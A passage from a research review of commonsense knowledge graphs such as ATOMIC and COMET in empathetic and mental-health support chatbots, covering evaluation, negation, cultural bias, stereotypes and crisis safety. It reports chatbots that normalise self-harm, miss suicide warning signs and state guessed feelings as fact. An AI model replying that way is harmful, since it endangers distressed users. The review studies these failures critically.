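*P*(emotion) = *P*(conversation) × *P*(description) × *P*(connected words) × *P*(COMET's inferences)

Each term on the right is the probability of the emotion according to one source. If the conversation suggests "sad" and "lonely" equally, for example, a description about having nobody to talk to can make "lonely" the more probable emotion. COMET's inferences also come partly from the description, so the description affects the result both directly and through COMET.

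Removing the connections among COMET's inferences lowered IAMM's accuracy to 51.48%, and removing those among the words lowered it to 52.43%. Both versions still scored far higher than CEM. Yang and colleagues do not report a version without the description, so their results don't show how much of the lead would remain without it. They acknowledge that IAMM relies on the description and that some datasets lack one.

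A deployed system would not normally have a written description of the person's situation. A support service could ask people to describe their problem before the chat, as ESConv did. Accuracy would probably still be lower than on EmpatheticDialogues, where people wrote their descriptions to illustrate an emotion word chosen from a list.

IAMM's human evaluation also shows that emotion accuracy is only loosely related to the quality of replies. IAMM's emotion accuracy was about 14 points higher than that of two earlier systems, SEEK and ESCM, but its lead in empathy was much larger over SEEK than over ESCM. Three crowdworkers preferred IAMM's replies for empathy in 33.6% of comparisons with SEEK and preferred SEEK's in 20.2%. Against ESCM, the figures were 23.5% and 20.0%.

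### Small networks and larger ones

CEM has 17.49 million parameters. It starts from pretrained word vectors and learns the rest from EmpatheticDialogues. The BART version of COMET that supplies its inferences is about 23 times as large. CEM's gains may therefore come partly from access to a much larger language model, and not only from the graph's knowledge.

Training on more conversations seems to help more than COMET does. In tests by Rashkin and colleagues, a model with 85 million parameters and no graph, pretrained on 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, had a perplexity of 21.24. CEM's perplexity was 36.11. The figures are not strictly comparable, because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into words, but the gap is far larger than any in CEM's ablations.

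The gains from IAMM's method almost disappeared with larger models. Yang and colleagues gave two LLMs the connected words that IAMM had found. Emotion accuracy rose from 62.16% to 62.6% for ChatGLM3, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, and from 37.9% to 38.51% for GPT-3.5, which they did not fine-tune. ChatGLM3 did better than IAMM even without these words.

GPT-3.5's accuracy was slightly lower than CEM's, but this is weak evidence that CEM is better at recognizing feelings. CEM was trained on EmpatheticDialogues, so it could learn how the dataset's workers used the 32 labels, such as when they preferred "terrified" to "afraid". GPT-3.5 didn't have that advantage. The previous section's comparisons of LLM replies with and without COMET are more relevant to whether the graph also helps LLMs.

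### Readers' ratings and users' experience

The people who judged CEM, DCC and IAMM had not taken part in the conversations. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) tested whether such readers can stand in for users. It started with 1,920 conversations in which crowdworkers played the speaker in 480 situations from EmpatheticDialogues, chatted with one of four chatbots, including MIME, and then rated it. Other workers then read the same conversations and rated them.

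For individual conversations, the correlation between readers' and users' ratings was only 0.32, so readers' ratings explained about a tenth of the variation in users' ratings. Readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.05 and 0.11, where 0 is chance. Users rated the chatbots differently depending on whether the situation was positive or negative, but readers did not.

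Readers' ratings agreed more closely with users' ratings when averaged for each system, with a correlation of 0.97. But readers could clearly separate only one chatbot from the others, while users found finer differences. Readers can probably identify a very good or very bad system, but they are much less reliable for a comparison as close as DCC with CEM. The users in this study were acting out someone else's situation, so even their ratings only approximate how a person with the problem would respond.

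LLM judges' ratings match people's in some studies but not in others. GPT-4's ratings of individual conversations correlated at 0.58 with users' ratings, much better than the human readers' did. In an earlier paper, *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting* (2023), Svikhnushina and Pu had an LLM play the speaker as well as rate the chatbots, and its system-level scores correlated at 0.95 with users' ratings. However, *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024) compared GPT-4o's and people's ratings of responses to emotional stories and found a correlation of 0.35 for affective empathy and only 0.02 for cognitive empathy. This is a concern for research on commonsense graphs, which are mainly meant to improve cognitive empathy.

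Newer automatic measures have not solved the problem. *ER-EDF* (2026) tested one on spoken dialogue and found that it agreed with people 75% of the time about which of two responses was more empathetic. However, the size of the difference in its scores correlated only weakly with people's preferences (0.25).

Better evaluation could also reveal faults that the usual tests miss. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 21 systems and found several weaknesses in how researchers had evaluated them. It concluded that recent systems lack specificity and diversity and do not adequately reflect what the speaker has said. COMET's inferences should improve specificity and reflection, but perplexity, Distinct-n and emotion accuracy do not measure either directly.

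Users' own ratings have limits too. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people in physical activity, one of them designed to lack empathy. Some participants rated that version the most empathetic, although the difference was obvious to the researchers. The study still found that participants benefited from a more empathetic coach, even when they did not prefer one. A commonsense graph could likewise help users in ways they do not notice, or please them without helping. None of the tests of CEM, DCC or IAMM measured what happened to anyone after the conversation.

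## When the typical inference is wrong for the person

COMET generates what usually goes with an event, so it is most likely to be wrong about people whose situation is unusual or who say that the usual thing did not happen. Average scores can hide these errors, which researchers have measured most directly for negation.

### Negated events

Someone looking for support might write "I didn't get the job" or "Nobody called", but Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues (2021), in *I'm Not Mad*, found that only 2.1% of ATOMIC's events are negated. COMET is therefore trained on few examples of negation and often treats a negated event as if it weren't negated. Given "X opposes racism" (X is short for PersonX), COMET inferred that X intends to be a racist. For "X scarcely gets sunburned", its top five reactions were "burned", "hurt", "sick", "sad" and "satisfied", but only "satisfied" fits.

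Jiang and colleagues built ANION, a graph of 22,483 events that negate or contradict events in ATOMIC, with about 627,000 inferences written by crowdworkers. Some events use "not", and others use different negative wording, such as "never", "no longer" or "refuses". The rest contradict the original event without any negative word, such as eating a salad instead of a hamburger.

The researchers then trained one COMET model on ATOMIC and another on ATOMIC and ANION together. They took 100 ATOMIC events and their negated counterparts, generated ten inferences for each event and relation, and had five crowdworkers judge every inference. The table gives the percentage judged plausible.

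| Type of event | Trained on ATOMIC | Trained on ATOMIC and ANION |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.18% | 53.61% |
| With "not" | 35.84% | 45.42% |
| With other negative wording | 36.89% | 46.88% |
| Contradiction without a negative word | 46.70% | 50.65% |

Between five and six in ten of the original model's inferences about ordinary events were plausible, compared with between three and four in ten for events with "not". Training on ANION cut the gap from 19 percentage points to 8, but most inferences about events with "not" were still implausible.

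The extra training slightly lowered the score for ordinary events. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the new model's inferences being less generic and more dependent on context. For "X is really sad", the original model's effects included "cries", "gets depressed" and "takes medication", while the new model's included "thinks about the past" and "thinks about what they did". Crying is a safer guess about sad people in general, but the second set is more useful to a listener, who could ask what has been on the person's mind. "Takes medication" would be a poor basis for replying to someone who has had a bad week. The lower score may therefore overstate how much the extra training would hurt in dialogue. A third model, trained on ATOMIC and only the "not" events from ANION, scored higher than the original on ordinary events (58.11%) and nearly as high as the new model on events with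 "not" (44.94%).

### Why reversing the inference does not work

Removing the "not", querying COMET and reversing its answers would not fix the problem, because an inference can hold for both an event and its negation. In the notation used earlier, a high value of *p*(*i* | *e*, *r*) does not make *p*(*i* | not *e*, *r*) low.

Jiang and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't put a potato in the oven. Putting it in the oven suggests that the person wants to make dinner, but someone who leaves it out may want dinner too. People rarely mention something that didn't happen unless it matters, and the potato may have gone into the microwave instead. Similarly, someone who didn't get a job probably still had to apply for it and still needs the money, although they are unlikely to be "happy". A program has to decide separately for each inference whether it still holds when the event didn't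 happen.

Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier to make this decision. When they applied it to the original model's inferences about events with "not", workers judged 45.59% of the inferences it kept to be plausible, compared with 25.96% of those it rejected. The classifier is useful, but it also discards plausible inferences, perhaps partly because of how the researchers made its training examples. If workers had recorded an inference for only one of two opposite events, the researchers treated it as false for the other, though they acknowledge that more annotation would show some of these inferences to be true of both.

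Replacing COMET with an LLM does not remove the problem. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight LLMs on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. The study did not test feelings, but if the same pattern applies, a model would be most likely to overlook "not sad" when it is most confident in predicting sadness, such as after a death.

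*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), by contrast, found that open-weight LLMs, whose parameters anyone can download, can understand negation, partly by representing the meaning of the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The two results are compatible, since a model can have a mechanism for negation that works but is sometimes too weak. The failure rates could also be much lower in dialogue, because "I don't feel sad" is an ordinary sentence, whereas questions about what is not a capital are odd.

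### A message about a funeral

An example shows what else ATOMIC's relations leave out. Suppose a user writes, "I haven't slept properly since the funeral, and I don't feel sad." The message contains at least three events: the user went to a funeral, has slept badly, and does not feel sad. The table shows phrases a person might write for these events, not output from COMET.

| Relation | What it can hold | What has no place in it |
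|---|---|---|
| xIntent | "to say goodbye", as the reason for going to the funeral | A reason for the bad sleep or the missing sadness, which the user did not choose |
| xNeed | "to lose someone", before the funeral | How close the user was to the person who died, and how the user slept before |
| xWant | "to get some sleep" | How sure the user is of wanting it, or whether they also want something else |
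| xEffect | "is tired the next day" | How many nights this has gone on, and how bad they are |
| xReact | "numb", "relieved" | Whether one person feels both, and that sadness in particular is missing |

The funeral may have been two days ago or last spring, and a good reply depends on which. ATOMIC has no relation for how long something lasts. ATOMIC-2020 can record that bad sleep follows a funeral, but not how long it continues. A worker could have written "sleeps badly for weeks", since the answers are free text, but COMET would then learn it as a typical effect of funerals, not as a fact about this user.

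The word "properly" is just as vague. It could describe someone who wakes an hour early or someone who lies awake all night. ATOMIC's inferences have no intensity scale like the one in ESConv, so "tired" and "exhausted" are two different phrases, with nothing to mark one as stronger than the other.

PersonX also has no history. The user may have slept badly for years, buried another relative last month, or stopped speaking to the person who died, and any of these would change what the message means. *PCoKG* (2026) describes a graph, inspired by ATOMIC, that takes personality into account, but two people with similar personalities can have very different histories. In the dissertation *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense*, Finch (2024) objects that ATOMIC bases its inferences on isolated descriptions of situations, while a message needs to be read in the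 context of its conversation. A dialogue system can recover some of the user's history from earlier messages, but only if the user has mentioned it and the system keeps it.

If ATOMIC lists both "sad" and "relieved" for an event, the list doesn't show whether different people may feel one or the other, or the same person may feel both. A supporter needs to tell these cases apart, because someone who is relieved after a long illness in the family may also feel bad about being relieved.

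A missing feeling is even harder to represent. *UnCommonSense* (2022) explains that a statement absent from a knowledge base is normally unknown, not false. Ascent, for example, does not state that elephants have eyes. So if "sad" were missing from the reactions to an event, a program could not conclude that people do not feel sad. ATOMIC's "none" does not help either, because it means that a worker found no answer at all. A worker could write "not sad", but ATOMIC would store this as one more phrase, with no link to "sad". CEM's average under xReact would then include a vector for "sad", although its encoder might reduce the effect.

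Finally, the user may not know what they feel. "I don't feel sad" could mean that they are numb, relieved, angry or too tired to tell, and none of the relations can record that the feeling is still unknown. COMET's probabilities do not help, because "sad" could have a high probability after a funeral even though this user has just ruled it out.

A system that ignores the uncertainty may state a guess as a fact. Finch found this error in replies ChatGPT wrote from a set of commonsense inferences. In the funeral example, "You must be heartbroken" would contradict the user. It would be better to ask how long the nights have been like this, or what the user has been feeling instead. The answers could supply the information that the relations leave out, and both questions would be reasonable even if every inference from the graph were correct.

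### Whose common sense the graph records

An inference that is typical in one country may be unusual in another. ANION's crowdworkers were in the United States, and Jiang and colleagues warn that this biases the graph towards North American perspectives. ATOMIC is also in English, and its workers came from the same online marketplace. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes ATOMIC and similar graphs as largely English-centric. ATOMIC does not record which culture an inference comes from, so its users cannot tell a local custom from a near-universal reaction.

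Expectations about a funeral can differ widely between countries. Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, asked people in the United States and India adapted versions of ATOMIC's questions about six occasions, including weddings, births and funerals. They added questions that ATOMIC lacks, such as how long the event lasts and who takes part. US participants said a funeral takes a few hours, while Indian participants said it takes 13 days and has about twice as many people attending. US participants listed the spouse as the most important person, followed by the pastor or priest, while Indian participants named the father, the son and the family.

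For the user in the example, "since the funeral" could therefore mean since one afternoon or since the end of almost two weeks of rites. A system that assumed the wrong meaning could badly misjudge how long the user has slept poorly, who has been in the house, and whether the user has had any time alone.

The study was a pilot with 77 responses, and some occasions had only five from each country. It shows that answers to ATOMIC-style questions can differ greatly, but not how often they do. Acharya and colleagues also used nationality as their only marker of culture, which is crude for two large countries with several religions each. All participants answered in English, so the survey probably missed some of the differences within India.

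Researchers have since built resources that cover more cultures. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* lists several, including CANDLE, which draws on the web, and CultureBank, which collects descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok and Reddit. It also introduces a graph of actions, intentions and consequences in different cultures, linked in chains and drawn from an LLM's knowledge. For Chinese, *PCoKG* mentions C³KG, a 2022 commonsense graph for conversations, and a later graph of emotional knowledge.

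These resources could correct some of the errors caused by assuming American customs. But a system must first identify which culture applies, and guessing from a user's name or spelling would itself be stereotyping. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that work like theirs could reinforce stereotypes. The inferences would also still describe only what is typical within a culture, and an Indian user may have attended a funeral that lasted an hour. Letting the user describe what happened would usually be safer.

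### Stereotypes in ConceptNet and COMET

Crowdworkers may also record prejudice as common sense. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, looked for this in ConceptNet, where the entries include one linking "lawyer" to "dishonest". They collected more than 100,000 triples about 329 target words for nationalities and ethnic groups, genders, religions and professions. For each target *t*, they calculated the percentage of negative statements:

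*O*⁻(*t*) = 100 × (negative statements about *t*) / (all statements about *t*)

They calculated the percentage of positive statements in the same way, because generalisations can also be flattering. Two programs classified the statements, one by sentiment (how positive or negative the language is) and the other by regard (how favourably a statement presents the group).

Overall, 4.5% of the ConceptNet statements were positive or negative by sentiment and 3.4% by regard, but the shares varied widely between groups. Negative regard reached 17% for one target, and "muslim" had a high share of negative sentiment. "Psychologist", the study's closest link to mental health, had high shares of both positive and negative regard.

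Mehrabi and colleagues then examined a COMET model trained on ConceptNet. It generated triples in which "muslim" causes terrorism and "mexican" causes poverty. For religious groups, negative regard averaged about 25%, higher than the figure for any single group in ConceptNet. The comparison is inexact because the researchers had COMET generate ten answers for every relation, including relations that hardly apply to a religion. Still, a model can produce more prejudice than someone would find by reading the graph it was trained on.

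The researchers tried to fix this by removing every triple that the programs had classified as positive or negative, then retraining COMET on the rest. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Quality according to people | 55.8 | 49.9 |

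People judged more of the output neutral, but the quality score, which reflects whether the triples were valid, fell by about six points. The programs' mistakes may explain some of the loss. When Mehrabi and colleagues compared the regard classifier with human labels for ConceptNet, it found 70% of the prejudiced statements, but only 34% of the statements it flagged were prejudiced, so the filter probably removed many harmless triples.

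The same filter would work badly for ATOMIC because an empathetic system needs negative reactions such as "ashamed" and "grieving." A useful filter would have to distinguish a person's negative feelings from negative judgments about that person.

The study did not measure bias in ATOMIC. It tested a story-writing model trained on both ConceptNet and ATOMIC, but those results do not show which graph was responsible for any bias. Later work sometimes leaves this unclear. For example, *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024) cites Mehrabi and colleagues when it warns that ATOMIC-2020 may contain biases about gender, occupation and nationality. The warning is reasonable, especially because ATOMIC-2020 includes triples copied from ConceptNet, but the cited study measured bias in other resources.

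Sotnikova, Cao and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence in *Analyzing Stereotypes in Generative Text Inference Tasks*. They tested a COMET model trained on ATOMIC, along with two models trained for logical inference. They put social groups into everyday situations, such as holding a cup or having a child, and judged a sample of 1,281 inferences themselves. About 28% contained a stereotype they knew, with similar rates for all three models. When the person with a child was Hispanic, for example, COMET inferred that others see them as untrustworthy. When the person had been in prison, COMET inferred that they get arrested.

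The 28% figure is rough because there were only four annotators, "maybe" counted as a stereotype, and two annotators chosen at random gave the same answer 61% of the time. Stereotypes were especially common for socioeconomic groups, which is a more useful result for emotional support. For "poor", 67% of the inferences contained one, although this is based on only about 20 examples. Many people who seek support have money problems, and mentioning being poor or homeless may change the inferences a user gets for the same event.

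The stereotypes about named groups probably come mainly from the text on which COMET's language model was first trained, rather than from ATOMIC's triples, because ATOMIC's events refer to everyone as PersonX. In *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues (2022) trained COMET with three language models and two knowledge bases to separate these sources. Larger models were more nuanced in their biases overall but more biased in certain categories, which the researchers attribute to what the models had learned before training on the graph.

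### Stigma about mental illness

None of these studies covers people with a mental illness. Sotnikova and colleagues list disability among the subjects they left out, and there seems to be no published test of ATOMIC, ConceptNet or COMET for stigma about mental illness. This is a serious omission because researchers use these resources in systems for mental health support.

There is reason to expect some stigma, especially under xAttr, the relation that describes how others see PersonX. If the event were "PersonX goes to a psychiatric hospital", a worker could answer "dangerous" as an accurate report of what many people think, and raters could accept it as valid for the same reason. MISC uses xAttr when it replies to people seeking support.

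The sentiment measure used for ConceptNet would find only part of the problem. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) points out that stigma goes beyond negative sentiment, toxicity and hate speech. It can also present people as pitiable, incompetent or to blame for their condition, sometimes without hostile language. The results for "poor" show a similar gap, since only a third of the stereotyped inferences were negative.

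Most of the direct evidence is about LLMs. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) examined models' written reasoning about people with various psychological conditions and about a comparison case with ordinary daily troubles. Earlier research had found no stigma in models' final answers about the comparison case, but in the reasoning, most models treated ordinary difficulties as symptoms of an illness. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 18 stigmatizing passages about daily troubles, compared with 40 to 58 for the other models. Models were more likely to make this error when asked to act as a therapist.

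COMET infers "gets depressed" and "takes medication" from "X is really sad", which resembles this error. Some very sad people do take medication, and a single example does not show how common the pattern is. But it suggests testing whether a system treats ordinary sadness as illness. A person who is sad after a funeral may not be ill, and a reply that implies otherwise could alarm them.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) compared LLMs with 1,171 members of the US public surveyed in 2018. GPT-4o showed less stigma than the public toward depression, and a similar level toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia. If ATOMIC's crowdworkers held views like those of the public, their answers could be more stigmatizing than an LLM's for some conditions. However, they were describing short everyday events, few of which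 are likely to mention a diagnosis.

Researchers could adapt the method of Sotnikova and colleagues by giving COMET the same everyday event with and without a diagnosis, such as "PersonX has a child" and "PersonX, who has schizophrenia, has a child", and comparing the inferences. The annotators should include people who have had the condition, because the original study found that whether someone recognised a stereotype depended on their background and knowledge of the group.

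## Risks when a user describes distress

A wrong inference about a promotion or a new puppy is usually harmless. If the user is grieving, afraid of a partner or thinking about suicide, a similar error can stop them from saying more or hide the danger they are in. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* acknowledges that misreading a user's emotional state, or giving overconfident advice, could cause harm in such situations.

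### Four ways an inference can do harm

The messages, inferences and replies in this table are constructed examples, not output from COMET or any real system.

| Message | Inference | Harmful reply | Step responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My husband moved out on Sunday." | xReact: sad | "You must miss him terribly." | Writing the reply |
| "My boyfriend hit me because I came home late." | xIntent: to have fun | "You only wanted some fun, but it upset him." | Choosing the event and PersonX |
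| "I'm so tired of everyone at home." | xWant: to be alone | "Try spending a few days by yourself." | Turning the inference into advice |
| "I gave my sister the dog and paid everyone back. I feel calm now." | xReact: relieved | "Well done, that must be a weight off your mind!" | Designing the graph without a measure of risk |

In the example of the husband, the inference is reasonable because many people are sad when a partner leaves, but the reply states a likely feeling as a fact. If the husband was violent, his wife may be relieved or frightened, and a reply that assumes she is grieving makes it harder for her to say so. Some systems treat the inference as fact even before they generate a reply. For instance, the prompts that Chen and colleagues gave to LLMs include COMET's guess as a plain statement, such as "He feels embarrassed".

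The risk of misstating a user's feelings at least once grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose a system names one feeling the user has in each reply and is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten correct replies in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

In the example of the boyfriend, the error occurs before the system queries COMET. The user is the subject of only one event, coming home late, so a system that treats the user as PersonX gets a motive for being late. The reply then gives that motive as the reason for the violence. Deng and colleagues define xIntent as "the reason why X would cause the event", which assumes that X caused it, yet CEM queries COMET for an intent for every message.

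LLMs can also confuse people's roles in an event. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user had seen several men rape a woman who worked with them on a building site. For the oEffect relation, the LLM wrote that the woman might be distressed from "witnessing" the incident, as if she had been a bystander. The final reply still recommended medical and psychological help for her, so the error caused no visible harm in this case.

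Advice can also go wrong, because xWant covers what people tend to want after an event, which may be bad for them. Someone who is tired of their family may well want to be alone, but a supporter who suspected suicidal thoughts would not suggest it. Hossain and colleagues' system already turns xNeed into advice, and KEMI uses xWant to search the HEAL graph for responses, so a typical wish can influence what KEMI recommends.

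Even sensible advice can be unhelpful if the person has not asked for it. In *Muffin*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) cite research suggesting that advice without permission can work less well than using no particular skill. They trained an LLM to rate replies on ESConv for empathy, coherence and communication skill, and to flag habits that motivational interviewing discourages. It flagged 11.5% of KEMI's replies for poor skill, the highest share among five systems, though the lowest was 8.6%.

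In the example of the dog, the reply would still be dangerous even if the inference were correct. Someone who gives away a pet, settles their debts and becomes calm may be preparing to die. A trained supporter would ask about this, but ATOMIC has no relation that would prompt the question. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) treats hopelessness and emptiness as high-risk signals, along with suicidal intent and self-injury, whereas ATOMIC stores "hopeless" as a reaction in the same way as "annoyed".

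Later steps can further weaken the information about a user's feelings. CEM averages "hopeless" with the other four reactions, DCC's filter almost removes xReact from the vectors its decoder uses, and EmpRes does not use the client's own reactions when a message is negative. These choices may be harmless in everyday conversation, but that information could matter most when a user describes distress.

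*BEACON-SP* (2026) describes a clinical knowledge graph for assessing suicide risk, built from synthetic patient records. Its test has 1,500 questions about 100 patients, covering stressors, protective factors (things that reduce the risk), changes over time and access to lethal means. ATOMIC can hold a few related phrases, but it has no relations for protective factors or lethal means, and it stores nothing about individual patients.

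### Safety tests of graph-based systems

No published study appears to have tested the safety of an ATOMIC- or COMET-based dialogue system with real or simulated suicidal users. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for using these systems in mental health support.

Srivastava and colleagues write that EmpRes's handling of "extreme cases such as suicidal thoughts" needs improvement, but they report no test of it. They also found that about 10% of a random sample of replies lacked either a suitable emotional influence or relevant commonsense knowledge. In one published error, a client with an eating disorder described struggling with control, and EmpRes told the client they were "so much more than just being scared about this". The reply is kind but contains no question about the client's eating or safety.

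Hossain and colleagues included a safety rating in their evaluation of replies to crime victims. They defined safety as protecting privacy and obeying the law, and their three evaluators had degrees in linguistics or computer science. All six systems scored a perfect 1.0, yet in a published example, one of them responded to the rape on the building site by suggesting that the user tell the woman to avoid the site in future. A perfect score on this measure is therefore not evidence that a system can recognise or respond to danger.

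Few other researchers measured safety. Lee and colleagues' review of research up to May 2024 lists a human safety rating for only one study. That rating covered harmful, offensive or legally sensitive content, so it would miss a cheerful reply to someone saying goodbye.

*Muffin* gives some idea of how often these systems' replies are unhelpful, though the study did not focus on people in crisis. An LLM rater judged 63% of TransESC's replies and 71% of KEMI's to be helpful. Both systems use COMET, but a version of BlenderBot without it scored 65%, so COMET is not clearly responsible for the unhelpful replies. Wang and colleagues suggest that noise in the generated knowledge may explain TransESC's low coherence score. The LLM rater made mistakes in about 9% of test cases, so small differences between systems mean little.

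The closest test with people in crisis, *SAGE* (Aharon, Ben Dayan and colleagues, 2026), used another kind of graph. It used chats from an online crisis hotline, all of which volunteers had marked as involving suicidal thoughts. SAGE suggests replies to the volunteer and does not talk to the person in crisis. Aharon and colleagues criticise earlier systems for relying on general commonsense knowledge when specialised clinical protocols were needed.

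SAGE's graph links each message to its conversation, to nearby messages and to categories of suicide risk. The categories come from a lexicon of more than 4,000 phrases in 20 groups, including hopelessness, feeling like a burden and suicidal intent. Parts of the lexicon are based on established questionnaires, such as the Columbia scale for suicidal behaviour. SAGE uses the graph to choose whether to reflect what the person said, explore it further or make a suggestion. An LLM then writes a reply that follows this choice.

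A clinical psychologist labelled the volunteers' strategies in 150 conversations, which gave 2,258 points at which SAGE could suggest a reply. SAGE predicted the strategies better than the other systems tested, including general-purpose LLMs, and its replies also did better when a human expert compared them blind. These results are encouraging for specialised graphs, particularly because the conversations were real.

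However, the study did not measure how often SAGE missed danger. All the conversations involved suicidal thoughts, so the study could not show whether SAGE would distinguish someone at risk from someone having a bad day. SAGE also links a message to a risk category only if the message contains an exact phrase from the lexicon. The graph has 846 such links for 5,325 messages, so at most 16% of the messages have one. Exact matching avoids many false alarms, but it would miss the message about the dog unless the lexicon contained a phrase from it.

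### General chatbots and users in crisis

*When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of general and specialised LLM chatbots. Eight experienced counsellors played difficult clients and talked to Chinese chatbots without knowing which was which. Seven of the eight chatbots were designed for emotional support, and the other, Doubao, was a general-purpose LLM. Each counsellor tried three of them and then gave an interview of about 45 minutes.

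The counsellors said the chatbots often missed indirect signs of danger and treated them as ordinary distress or casual goodbyes. Many offered a little empathy and then advice, without finding out enough about the problem. Some took metaphors literally or sided with the client too strongly. Doubao received the highest ratings overall, but Yang and colleagues rightly treat the ratings as descriptive because they cover only 24 conversations.

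The researchers then tested 17 systems, using an LLM to simulate clients based on 50 difficult cases. The simulated clients could withhold information, reject help or become more upset during the conversation. Nearly all the systems did much worse than with a cooperative simulated client, and even the strongest struggled to improve the client's mood. But the researchers did not instruct the LLM to produce high-risk messages, because of its safety controls. The larger test therefore provides little evidence about how the systems handle suicide risk, which the counsellors had identified as a weakness.

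*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) examined Replika, a popular companion app. AI personas representing different vulnerable groups had 1,674 exchanges with the app across 25 high-risk scenarios. Replika frequently mirrored or normalised what the personas disclosed, including self-harm, restricting food and violent fantasies, when it should have redirected them. Because the personas were artificial, the study does not measure how these responses affect real users.

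This failure could easily occur in a graph-based system. MIME was designed to mirror whether a user's emotion is positive or negative, and CEM learns to imitate ordinary listeners. If someone says that cutting themselves brings relief, COMET may infer "relieved", and a reply that affirms the relief would normalise self-harm. The counsellors' complaint about early advice also applies to TransESC. When a seeker who felt like a failure said they were still trying, it moved on to suggestions.

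These failure rates do not apply to CEM or KEMI, because Replika is a commercial product with its own design and rules, while CEM and KEMI are research models trained on small datasets. A good result for an LLM would not apply to them either. Developers often train LLMs to recognise explicit statements about suicide and suggest a helpline, but CEM's training included no such step. In tests by Yang and colleagues, large general LLMs were usually more robust than specialised systems. This gives some reason to expect small graph-based models to do worse, although nobody has tested them in the same way.

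Newer tests examine more closely how danger develops. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compare companion apps with general LLMs as a simulated user moves from suicidal thoughts to planning. They assess how severe the user's risk is, whether the chatbot recognises it, and what the chatbot does. *EMPATH* (2026) introduces 19 measures, including whether a chatbot monitors rising risk and whether it encourages dependence. It tests the whole product, including its instructions and safety filters, because the underlying model may behave differently on its own. Researchers could apply the same tests to a system that includes COMET.

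### The case for imperfect tools

The best argument for these systems is that many people have no one else to turn to. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the advocacy group Mental Health America, which found that more than 55% of the 50 million Americans with mental health problems had not received the treatment they needed. Lee and colleagues list cost, time, distance and shame among the reasons people go without help. A chatbot is available at night and may feel easier to talk to than a stranger. Most users in the EmpRes study said they had found the chatbot effective.

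It would be unfair to compare a chatbot only with a skilled therapist. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, an imperfect but attentive reply might be an improvement. But the same person may have nobody to correct the chatbot's mistakes, and a reply that blames them or misses a warning sign could also make them less willing to look for help elsewhere.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of rare but serious failures, because a system could satisfy nearly all its users while failing everyone in immediate danger. If one user in 100 were in immediate danger, a random group of 55 users, the number in the EmpRes study, would have a 58% chance of including none of them (0.99⁵⁵).

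The shortage of care is a better argument for helping human supporters than for replacing them. Aharon and colleagues point out that hotline volunteers often handle several conversations at once and risk burnout and errors. A system that suggests replies could save volunteers time, and they can reject bad suggestions. The benefit would be smaller than with a chatbot working alone, because the service would still need enough volunteers.

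### Asking, checking and handing over

Asking about a feeling is usually safer than asserting it. To the user whose husband moved out, a system could say, "How have you been since he left?" COMET's inference can still be useful here, because it suggests a topic to ask about. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right for this user, *c* the harm done by asserting a wrong guess, and *a* the cost of asking. Asserting is worthwhile only if:

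(1 − *p*) × *c* < *a*

With *p* = 0.8, *c* = 10 and *a* = 1, the expected harm is 2 for asserting and 1 for asking. These numbers are illustrative, and COMET does not supply *p* for an individual. But the formula shows why a guess good enough for a chat about a puppy may be too uncertain for a conversation about abuse.

The evidence for asking questions is indirect. The counsellors in the study by Yang and colleagues wanted more exploration and open questions before advice, but nobody seems to have compared questions with assertions in a COMET-based system. Yang and colleagues also list asking too many questions as a failure, and some people seeking support reply with only a word or two. Deng and colleagues found that early questions and suggestions reduced distress less than comfort did, so a system may need to acknowledge what the person has said before it asks for more.

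Developers can also train a system to avoid unhelpful replies. Wang and colleagues had models generate several replies to the same message and trained them to give the helpful ones higher probabilities. According to an LLM's ratings, the share of helpful replies rose from 63.2% to 66.0% for TransESC and from 70.9% to 72.3% for KEMI. Human evaluators also found the retrained versions of three systems, including KEMI, more helpful than the originals. These gains are far too small to make either TransESC or KEMI safe in a crisis.

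A separate risk check should read the user's own words and the whole conversation, because COMET's inferences may omit warning signs. It should also be able to override the normal reply. If it finds possible danger, the system can ask directly about suicidal thoughts, any plan and how soon the person might act. SAGE's definition of exploration includes this kind of question.

Such a check will raise false alarms. Suppose it detects 90% of people in danger and correctly clears 95% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, of whom 10 are in danger, it would detect 9 and miss 1. It would also flag about 50 of the other 990, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm should therefore normally lead to a careful question before anyone contacts the emergency services. The rating scale in *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) penalises replies that wrongly assume a crisis and frighten the user.

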